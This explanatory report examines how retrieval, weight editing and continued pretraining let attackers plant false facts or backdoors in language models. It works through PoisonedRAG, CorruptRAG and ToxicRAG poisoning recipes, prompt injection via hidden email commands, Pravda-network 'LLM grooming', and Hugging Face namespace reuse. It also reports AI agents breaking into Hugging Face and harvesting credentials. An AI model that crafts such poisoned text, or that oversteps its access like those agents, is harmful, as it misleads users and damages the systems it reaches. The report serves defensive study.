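# How retrieval, weight edits and continued pretraining each expose a language model's knowledge to corruption

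## How new knowledge reaches a model and what corrupting it means

A large language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During pretraining, the long first phase, the program predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text (the corpus) and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and then gave it substantial post-training.

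A model knows a fact if its weights make the right answer probable. Suppose an invented company, Norvane, has a chief executive named Ruiz. If the training corpus held enough news stories naming Ruiz, the finished model will answer "Ruiz" when someone asks who runs Norvane. The model has no entry for Norvane that an engineer could open and correct, and no record of the fact's date or which articles supplied it.

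Now suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "Hale", although Ruiz still runs the company and Hale never has. The attacker can exploit any of three update routes, which are the ways that people who build and operate models give them new knowledge: letting the model read documents when it answers, editing its weights directly, or training it further on new text.

### Why a model needs updating at all

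A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the knowledge stored in them goes out of date as the world changes. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) describes the model as tied to a fixed snapshot of the world, and includes a change of company chief executive among its examples of what goes out of date. Developers publish the date of the snapshot as a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* documentation gives May 2026 for a model released that July. In it, Anthropic promises not to retire the model before July 24, 2027, when the cutoff will be about fourteen months in the past. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may not have accurate information about anything more recent than its cutoff.

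The published cutoff date is also inexact. For a model released in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to May. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) probed models against successive versions of the same sources and found that the effective cutoff often differed drastically from the reported one, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old material. If Norvane had replaced Ruiz a month before the cutoff, the model might well still answer "Ruiz", because years of older articles would outweigh a few weeks of new ones.

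Developers sometimes update a model by continuing to train it, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) calls this impractical for large models and says it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model had already learned. Major updates are therefore rare, and cheaper methods can supply new knowledge between them.

### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides this into two steps. In the first, a retriever program converts the question and every text in the corpus into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, scores how similar each text is to the question, and keeps the k texts with the highest scores. In the second, the language model uses those texts to answer the question. The corpus may be a company's own files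 or the open web, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra with tools for searching both.

Retrieval adds a document to the model's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The new knowledge lasts as long as the document stays in the corpus and scores high enough to be retrieved. *ALAS* (2025) counts provenance among the method's advantages, since an answer can point to the text behind it.

An attacker using this route does not change the model. For the attack to work, a text naming Hale as Norvane's chief executive must enter the corpus and score among the top k when someone asks about Norvane. The model must then follow that text over any accurate text retrieved with it that names Ruiz.

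### Weight editing

A weight edit is a small computed change to chosen weights, meant to alter one or a few facts. The input is little more than the new fact itself (Norvane, chief executive, Hale). An algorithm then works out which weights to change, and by how much, so that the question leads to the new name. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model. Full fine-tuning touches 100% of the weights and needs thousands of examples, while ROME, a method that makes a rank-one edit to a single matrix, touches at most 1% of them and needs one example. Some knowledge-editing methods store the new fact in a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged, but "weight edit" here always means a change to the weights themselves.

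The change is stored in the saved file, so every copy includes it. It lasts until someone replaces the file or alters the same weights again. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports a test in which researchers made ten rounds of 50 edits each, then asked the model the questions from earlier rounds again. The performance of two well-known editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, had dropped markedly. An operator who makes many honest edits could therefore gradually erase a planted one without knowing it was there.

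To replace Ruiz with Hale, the attacker needs a copy of the weights, the small amount of computation the edit takes, and a way to get other people to run the altered file. The attacker doesn't need a document that persuades anyone, but getting people to run the file is hard.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the same next-word training on a large amount of newly collected text. This can change every weight by a small amount, and no single change corresponds to a single fact. The changes carry over into every later checkpoint and any model built from one.

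New knowledge can also fade after a model learns it. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve update methods on five models, giving them 283 recent findings from cancer trials in 48 weekly batches. The methods that trained the model further, which resemble continued pretraining on a much smaller scale, raised accuracy on the newest batch by up to 50 percentage points, but accuracy on earlier batches fell by about 20 to 30 points as later ones arrived. Retrieval showed no such decay because it left the model unchanged, so later updates had nothing to overwrite.

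Here the Norvane attacker publishes text naming Hale in places where a developer is likely to collect training data. The text has to survive the developer's filtering, and there must be enough of it to shift the weights toward Hale despite all the pages that name Ruiz. He may then have to wait many months for the model, which he cannot inspect in the meantime.

### How well the routes carry a fact

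False updates are added to a model in the same way as true ones, so experiments with true updates give a fair idea of what an attacker can expect. Liu and colleagues tried several update methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose training data ended in December 2023. They asked it about events of 2024 and 2025, which it could have learned only from an update, and about earlier history, which it may already have known. The table gives the share of correct answers. For recent events, it covers only the simplest type of question.

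| Method | Events of 2024–25 | Events before 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No update | 11% | 46% |
| Retrieval | 80% | 11% |
| Weight edit (ROME) | 3% | 11% |
| Weight edit (MEMIT) | 8% | 25% |
| Further training (LoRA) | 71% | 35% |

LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by adding a small set of new weights and training only those, leaving the old ones fixed. The editing methods did badly because the researchers applied them to a long stream of facts, but an attacker may want to change only one.

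The fall from 46% to 11% under retrieval is more relevant to corruption. The database held only recent facts, and the model apparently relied on them even for questions about earlier years that it could answer correctly without retrieval. If so, having "Ruiz" in the weights gives little protection against a retrieved page that names Hale.

Thede and colleagues got much less out of retrieval. Keyword search added only 11 points and found the right medical abstract among its top three results about 40% of the time. When they put the correct evidence straight into the prompt, the gains rose to between 20 and 50 points. A document, true or false, can affect the answer only if the search ranks it high enough to retrieve it. Both teams used models that are old or small by late-2026 standards, so the percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

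*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether implanted facts carried over into related contexts. Facts supplied in a prompt or by a weight edit stayed shallow. Training on many machine-written documents consistent with the fact often produced something that behaved like genuine knowledge, although claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle. An edited model might answer "Hale" when asked who runs Norvane but still sign a draft letter to shareholders as Ruiz. A model trained on enough false text would be more likely to get both wrong in the same way, which makes the error harder to notice.

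### The vocabulary of corruption

Write access is the ability to change what an update route feeds into the model. An employee who can edit the company's document store has write access. So does a stranger who, without anyone's permission, publishes a web page that the retriever or the training crawl will pick up. Poisoned text is text that an attacker has written or altered for a model to retrieve or learn from.

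Corruption takes two forms. A false-fact implant makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the subject comes up, so anyone who asks about Norvane is told about Hale. A backdoor has no effect until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an attacker who has planted a backdoor gets a loan whenever his application contains certain words. A backdoored model would name Hale only when the trigger was present and Ruiz otherwise, so ordinary checks by the bank or by Norvane itself would find nothing wrong.

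Researchers measure success by the attack success rate. Zou and colleagues define it over a list of M target questions, for each of which the attacker has picked a wrong answer in advance:

attack success rate = (target questions that receive the attacker's answer) ÷ M

So when they report 97% after adding five poisoned texts per question to a database of some 2.7 million, they mean that 97 in every 100 targeted questions came back with the planted answer. The figure doesn't measure the system's overall error rate or how the model would handle questions the attacker had not anticipated. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat such unanticipated questions as a separate and broader kind of target. Biasing every future conversation about Norvane's leadership, for example, is harder than getting "Hale" in reply to one known question. Of the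 64 attack papers they reviewed, 31 aim at this broader target.

### False facts and smuggled instructions

Documents that contain false facts can also contain commands. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden command that makes Claude send the user's private correspondence to the attacker. That attacker wants the model to act against its user, whereas the Norvane attacker only wants a wrong name in an answer. His document contains no instructions and states, as any business page might, that Hale is chief executive. A model that repeats this is answering from the documents supplied, as its operator built it to do.

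For that reason, progress against injected commands need not carry over to false information. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts at injection succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports 7.1% for its successor, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. These are large improvements in ignoring commands from the wrong source, but a model can ignore every command in a document and still repeat its false claim about who runs Norvane. Xu and colleagues likewise point out that detecting injected instructions may limit the harm once a text has reached the model but does not by itself keep poisoned text out of the corpus.

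The boundary is not always clear. An attacker can write an instruction whose only purpose is to produce a false answer, such as ordering the model to reply "Hale" when someone asks about Norvane. Zou and colleagues considered this approach weaker than planting a false statement, because an instruction is not designed to rank well in a search and existing detectors identify such commands with high accuracy. Those detectors miss a plain false statement because it contains no command.

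Official classifications also separate the two. According to the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and lists indirect prompt injection separately from poisoning. Slides by NIST's Apostol Vassilev divide attacks into those on training and those on a model in use. Continued pretraining belongs in the first group and retrieval in the second. Weight editing doesn't fit either group very well, because it happens after the developer finishes training and before the user asks anything.

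### What to ask of each route

Five questions bring out how the routes differ, and the Norvane attacker would want to know the answers as much as the defender.

1. Who can write to it? A private document store may admit a few hundred employees. The open web admits everyone, while a weight edit requires the file itself and a way to pass it on.
2. How much must they write? The amount might be one line of input for an edit, a handful of pages for retrieval, or, in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and British partners, 250 documents to plant a backdoor through pretraining.
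3. How many users does it affect? A poisoned file in one firm's document store misleads the people who use that firm's system. Tainted training text can reach every user of a model and of the models derived from it.
4. What evidence remains? Traceback means working back from a wrong answer to the text or weight change that caused it. With retrieval, an investigator can read the page that named Hale, provided that the system kept a log. With the other two routes she starts from billions of numbers, none of which has a label.
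5. What undoes it? Deleting a document takes seconds once someone has found it. Repairing weights usually calls for a trusted copy, a version known to predate the corruption, and that in turn requires knowing when the corruption began.

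## Who is able to write to each route

Someone who wants a model to answer "Hale" could write to different routes depending on whether they work at Norvane or are a stranger with a website. The table lists eight kinds of people who could plant a false answer. Its entries on cost and reach are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Who | Routes within reach | Access and money needed | Users affected | Trace left |
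|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can publish a web page or comment | Retrieval from the open web; continued pretraining, if a crawl collects the text | An account or a cheap website | People who ask about that subject; every user if a model learns it | A public page, which its owner can change or delete |
| Marketers | The same | Agency fees and skill at ranking in searches | People who ask what to buy | Pages that usually lead back to a client |
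| Fraudsters | Mostly retrieval from the open web | A few throwaway pages | Few, but each may lose money | Short-lived pages under false names |
| State propaganda networks | Retrieval from the open web; continued pretraining | Many automated sites and the money to run them for years | People who ask about wars and elections, in many languages | A very large body of public text |
| Employees who can upload documents | Retrieval from the employer's own store | A login | Colleagues and customers of one organisation | An upload record with a name, if the system keeps one |
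| Data suppliers | Continued pretraining; retrieval, if they sell a live feed | A contract, or a dataset that developers already use | Every user of each model trained on the data | The contract and the delivered files |
| People who upload models to public repositories | Weight editing, or further training of a copy | A free account and the computing for one edit | Whoever runs the file, and their customers | An upload history, but no list of the facts that changed |
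| Engineers with access to weights or training jobs | Weight editing; continued pretraining | A job and the right permissions | Potentially every user of the model | Access logs |

### Publishing on the open web

The people in the first four rows all have the same access, since anybody can put text on the public web. With money, they can publish more text and rank higher in search results, but money isn't always necessary. A BBC reporter planted a false claim in chatbot answers with a page on his own site, and fraudsters have done much the same with fake customer-support numbers. The same page may later enter a training crawl. People can also target training data more deliberately, by buying an expired domain that a dataset still lists or editing Wikipedia just before someone takes a snapshot of it.

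Marketers are working out how to tailor content so that AI models reliably draw on it more often, a practice called generative engine optimisation. The British think tank Demos discussed it in a July 2026 study of Russian propaganda. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report on the study, the Demos researcher Carl Miller was concerned that marketing firms are quickly developing skills that hostile actors could also use, though he did not accuse the firms of waging information war for states.

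### The Pravda network

The best-documented large-scale attempt to feed content to chatbots comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Most of these articles are copied. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels. That edition published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 700 a day, but by June 2026 it was down to about 100 a day.

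Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. One of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, found the pages so awkward for people to read that it suspected they were meant for another audience. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing and duplicating false stories online to manipulate language models' answers.

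The claim that the Pravda sites exist to corrupt AI chatbots is an inference. The group's own researchers mention only a "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez are more certain, and quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told a Moscow conference that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that a propagandist had the idea, but it doesn't establish why the Pravda sites exist.

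DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists, in the Community Notes that users attach to posts on X, and in chatbot answers. A developer who excludes the Pravda sites from a training crawl may therefore still collect some of their claims from Wikipedia.

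### What the audits measured

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Because the questions were built around known falsehoods, the 33% figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a false claim.

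In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In their own test in April 2025, they gave ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 prompts, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the claim.

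They offered data voids as a rival explanation. A data void is a subject on which reputable outlets have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. They reasoned that if grooming worked, Pravda links should turn up across all kinds of questions, but the 34 citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's questions accounted for 14, and the other 20 came from prompts that the team had matched to very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about broad claims that the mainstream press had already debunked produced almost none.

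The study was small and ran on a single day, but it is good evidence about when the links appear. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will dominate subjects that nobody else covers. Such a network can also invent the subject. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, an October 2026 brief from the Global Disinformation Index, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russian state-aligned sites claimed Russia had captured. According to the brief, mainstream outlets did not cover the capture because it had not happened. Data voids and deliberate grooming are compatible explanations, and Lawfare, a legal and security publication, also treats them as causes that operate side by side.

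The most recent tests fit the data-void account fairly well. In August 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to popular chatbots about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods from the previous eight months. The falsehoods were prominent enough for NewsGuard to have fact-checked them, and included the claim that Ukraine had shelled one of its own historic monasteries. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the links below them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

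GDI instead chose its questions from known data voids and got quite different results. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim, sometimes with a warning, in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (roughly 34%). Mistral was also inconsistent when asked eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, sometimes saying yes without qualification and sometimes saying there was no evidence for it. The choice of subject is the obvious difference between the two tests, but they also used different models and scoring, so the whole gap can't be attributed to it.

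Other recent figures answer other questions:

- NewsGuard's regular monitors cover false claims on all kinds of news, so they don't measure the Pravda network. They found that leading chatbots repeated 35% of such claims in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, and more than 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).
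- Demos tested five developers' models on 50 stories from one sanctioned Russian front organisation. It judged that 16.6% of answers used the material in a way that could help spread it, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI replied that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.
- In NDR's test, chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

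American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate the audience in the European Union. It multiplies the number of people who use chatbots for news by the share of news searches that concern Ukraine, the average number of prompts per visit, and 18%, a rate taken from chatbot tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The result is about 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers a month. The group calls this conservative, since it assumes that each person consults a chatbot for news only once a month. But the 18% rate makes the estimate higher, because ISD counted answers that cited any Russian state-attributed source, including the broadcaster RT, and deliberately biased some of its questions. An answer can cite RT to contradict it, so the estimate measures contact with Russian sources, not how many people were misled.

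Nearly all of this evidence concerns retrieval. The auditors traced answers to pages that chatbots had found through search, and The Decoder links the rise in repeated falsehoods in 2025 to the arrival of live web search, after which chatbots stopped declining to answer. The audits were not designed to test whether the network has changed any model's weights. Centrum.cz cites the 250-document experiment as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but that experiment planted a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase. Unlike such a phrase, a false claim about a well-covered war has to compete with a large amount of accurate text.

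If the press rarely mentions Norvane, a search may find only the attacker's few pages naming Hale, but if Norvane is well known, those pages must compete with thousands of articles naming Ruiz. Blocking known offenders may not help much when coverage is sparse. When GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 against 13), although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in 2025 but began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK.

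### Model repositories and abandoned names

An attacker can distribute an altered model through a public repository. The largest, Hugging Face, lets anyone with an account upload a model. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company uploaded an edited model under a name almost identical to the real developer's. This method works only if users miss the difference in spelling.

A model's name can stay the same after someone else takes control of it. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that each model on the site has an address made up of its author's username and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, somebody else can register the same username, recreate the address and put a different file there. Software that fetches the model by name will then download that file. The new owner doesn't have to trick anyone, because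 the instruction to download may have been in a company's code for years.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered this weakness. It found the same weakness in cloud providers' model catalogues and reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says the core problem remains for any organisation that relies on names alone. Models that an author has transferred to a new owner are also at risk. Unit 42 showed that the method is feasible but did not report criminals using it. An attacker could also use the weakness to run malicious code on the victim's machines, which would probably be worth more to most criminals than altering one fact.

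### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into the Hugging Face repository itself. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, traces the entry to a malicious dataset. Code hidden in the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and ran on a Hugging Face machine. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agents, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its own models' involvement on July 21.

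In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-made software bundles) and found them clean. But it confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services.

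Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, summarises the company's later findings that no unauthorised code change or package had shipped and that the machines investigators examined had made no writes to a database. He cautions that this does not prove the intruder lacked write access. The published findings show that an outsider got deep into the systems of a company that distributes other people's models, but they do not document any corrupted weights.

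### Whom the table leaves out

The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, organised partly by what an attacker is able to do (NIST, 2025), which makes it a useful check on the table. Vassilev's slides list four such capabilities: control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access, meaning the ability to send the model questions.

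Data suppliers and web publishers can influence the training set, and engineers and model uploaders can control a model. The table has no row for people who control source code, such as the programmers who maintain the software that loads datasets, ranks documents for retrieval or runs training jobs. Many of them work on open-source projects and have no connection to the companies that use their code. They could reach all three routes without editing any document or training text, for example by making the retriever favour one site. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can depend on such software, although the intruder did not control the company's source code.

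Everyone who uses a chatbot has query access, which normally doesn't include write access because the question isn't kept after the conversation ends. It becomes write access if the operator saves conversations for later retrieval or trains the next model on them. A user who repeatedly tells such a system that Hale runs Norvane is supplying it with text, much as a commenter on a public forum would be.

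Intruders don't need a separate row in the table, because someone who steals an employee's password gets the same access that employee has.

### Counting the writers

Retrieval is open to the most people, since a chatbot that searches the web may read a page that anyone put up that morning. Much the same people can write text for continued pretraining, but it must exist when the developer collects its data and must survive filtering. Weight editing is open to the fewest, because an editor must change the copy of the weights that people actually run. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI offers as a service, only OpenAI's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems could do that.

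Which route is open to the most people depends on how an organisation has set up its system. A hospital whose model retrieves only from a locked collection of guidelines may have three people who can change that collection. But if the hospital downloads its model by name from a public repository, and the author has since deleted the account, any stranger can supply the weights. More people can then change the weights than the retrieved text, which reverses the usual order. A private collection can also be more open than it looks, because a company's files often include emails and supplier documents that outsiders wrote.

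Few people can edit a developer's model weights, but one engineer with access could corrupt an answer for every user of the model, including those who have turned web search off.

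## Poisoned documents in a collection the operator owns

Suppose a bank lends money to Norvane, and the bank's staff use an assistant that answers questions from the bank's own document store. The store holds 200,000 files, including contracts, credit reports, minutes and saved emails. Some of these files name Ruiz as Norvane's chief executive. The attacker could be an employee who uploads a file, or an outsider whose document someone at the bank saves.

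Researchers have studied this kind of attack more than any other on retrieval. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting material in the knowledge source before any search takes place.

### How a question finds its documents

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each file into passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into its list of numbers, or vector, and an encoder does the same for each question that arrives. Zou and colleagues write the similarity between a question Q and a passage Tᵢ as

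S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

f_Q encodes questions and f_T encodes passages, and in some systems they are the same network. Sim is often the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that "Who runs Norvane?" becomes (0.80, 0.60) and a credit report naming Ruiz becomes (0.60, 0.80). Their score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. A canteen menu at (0.96, −0.28) scores only 0.60. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores:

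E(Q; D) = the k texts in the store D with the largest S(Q, Tᵢ)

The language model then receives the question together with those passages and produces

answer = LLM(Q, E(Q; D))

The score does not depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it or when. A memo naming Hale will rank about as high as the same memo naming Ruiz, because the two differ by one word.

### The two conditions

An attacker adds a set of poisoned texts, Γ, so that the retriever now searches D and Γ together. For each of his M target questions Qᵢ he wants the false answer Rᵢ, so he tries to choose Γ to maximise

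(1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. He can't maximise it directly, since that would take a view of the store, the retriever and the model that an outsider doesn't have. Zou and colleagues instead derive two conditions that each poisoned text P should meet:

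- **Retrieval condition:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The text must score among the top k.
- **Adoption condition:** LLM(Q, {P}) = R. Given P as its only context, the model must produce the false answer. (Zou and colleagues call this the generation condition.)

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. The adoption condition tests P alone, but in use the retriever may return P alongside passages that contradict it. The assumption is that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside other passages.

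The two conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would score very well but give the model nothing to answer with, while a persuasive passage might share so little with the question that it ranks too low. Zou and colleagues' attack, PoisonedRAG, therefore joins two pieces of text. One is a false statement of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote and rewrote until a model adopted it, in fewer than three attempts on average. The other serves only to raise the score, and an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself. The combined text then looks much like a question and answer on a company's help page.

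An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can instead adjust the opening words automatically to raise the score further. In the tests, this helped little and sometimes made the attack less effective, perhaps because it garbled the text.

### Five texts in a store of millions

Zou and colleagues used three public collections. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and HotpotQA pairs questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles with 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO pairs Bing searches with 8.8 million passages from the web. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, planted five poisoned texts per question and set k to five. The attacker could not see the store, the retriever or the answering model.

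Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of LLaMA-2, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions. Without the attack, the system running on PaLM 2 answered between 70% and 83% correctly.

The size of the store gave almost no protection. A poisoned text only has to outscore the passages that would otherwise rank near the top for one question, and millions of passages on other subjects don't affect that. When the researchers repeated the test on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack's success rate stayed between 94% and 100%.

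When the retriever returns five passages (k = 5), five poisoned texts can fill every place if each outscores the best clean passage. The model then receives five texts that agree with one another and nothing that contradicts them. Poisoned texts in fact made up between 89% and 100% of what the retriever fetched.

Testing the two pieces separately showed that the attack needs both conditions. When the texts only repeated the question, the retriever fetched them almost every time, but the model gave the false answer to at most 6% of questions. The false statements alone succeeded on 69% of questions from Natural Questions, 57% from MS-MARCO and all of those from HotpotQA. So a bank employee who knows nothing about retrieval and uploads five plain memos naming Hale would have a fair chance of success. An honest mistake could have the same effect, such as leaving a batch of old memos naming Ruiz's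 predecessor in the store.

The damage was also narrow. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned Natural Questions store 1,000 other questions. The retriever fetched a poisoned text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Staff at the bank who asked about other borrowers would have no reason to suspect the poisoning.

### One text against four

An attacker who plants N texts for a question can fill at most N of the k places in the context. With one text and k = 5, he can supply only one of the five passages. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by fixing the number of poisoned texts among the five. The table gives the share of questions for which the model gave the false answer.

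| Poisoned texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One or two poisoned texts can succeed even when they are outnumbered, partly because the other retrieved passages often don't contain the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the top five passages from an unpoisoned store were relevant. For most questions it was fewer than three, and only a few had four. Four genuine passages that all name Ruiz are therefore the worst case for the attacker. More often, the poisoned text competes with one or two that name Ruiz and some that discuss Norvane's loans.

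Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack, CorruptRAG, that uses only one text per question. Their attacker knows the right answer, which he can usually get by asking the system beforehand. The poisoned text describes that answer as outdated and gives the false one as current. The accurate passages then help the attacker, because most documents in the store would still name Ruiz if Hale had only just taken over. One version fills in a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose.

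On 100 questions from each of the same three collections, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time against GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one poisoned text, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o-mini named Brazil instead of Uruguay as the host and winner of the first World Cup.

Zhang and colleagues also added five texts stating the right answer for each question and doubled k to ten. The success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on 72% to 81% of questions across the three collections. Adding accurate documents therefore works well against a text that simply states a false answer, but much less well against one that falsely claims the facts have changed.

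This is hard to fix in the model because operators use retrieval so that new documents can override older ones and what the model learned in training. If Hale did replace Ruiz tomorrow, the first accurate memo about it would look a lot like CorruptRAG's poisoned text. A model that discounted such memos would resist the attack, but it would also keep naming Ruiz after he had left.

### A longer story

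*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extends the same idea, using a single narrative of up to about 220 words. The narrative gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to a list of authorities. The paper's example is about the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, in which Greg Wise played Willoughby. The false passage claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant. A language model answers the question from each draft, and the software revises the draft if the model doesn't give the false answer.

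Lu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, four small open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They also ran the older attacks, each limited to one text, and AuthChain, which backs a false answer with a chain of invented evidence. The table compares their results with those of Zhang and colleagues. Each range covers all three collections and all four models.

| Attack, one text per question | Zhang and colleagues (GPT models) | Lu and colleagues (small open models) |
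|---|---:|---:|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | 61–91% |

ToxicRAG came first or tied for first in all twelve pairings of a model with a collection, with a margin over the best rival of 0 to 11 percentage points. These results come from single runs that did not necessarily use the same questions for each attack, and Lu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The paper also reports a second set of results for Llama 3 under what appear to be the same settings, in which ToxicRAG scores 71% instead of 88% on Natural Questions and 70% instead of 80% on HotpotQA. Differences that large between runs could easily account for the margins.

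Lu and colleagues also used a tiny store. They indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, whereas the full collections contain millions. They then added 100 poisoned texts, one for each target question. On Natural Questions, nearly half of the passages retrieved were poisoned, many of them presumably written for other questions. The retrieval condition was therefore met almost automatically, and ToxicRAG's text was seldom retrieved alongside four honest passages.

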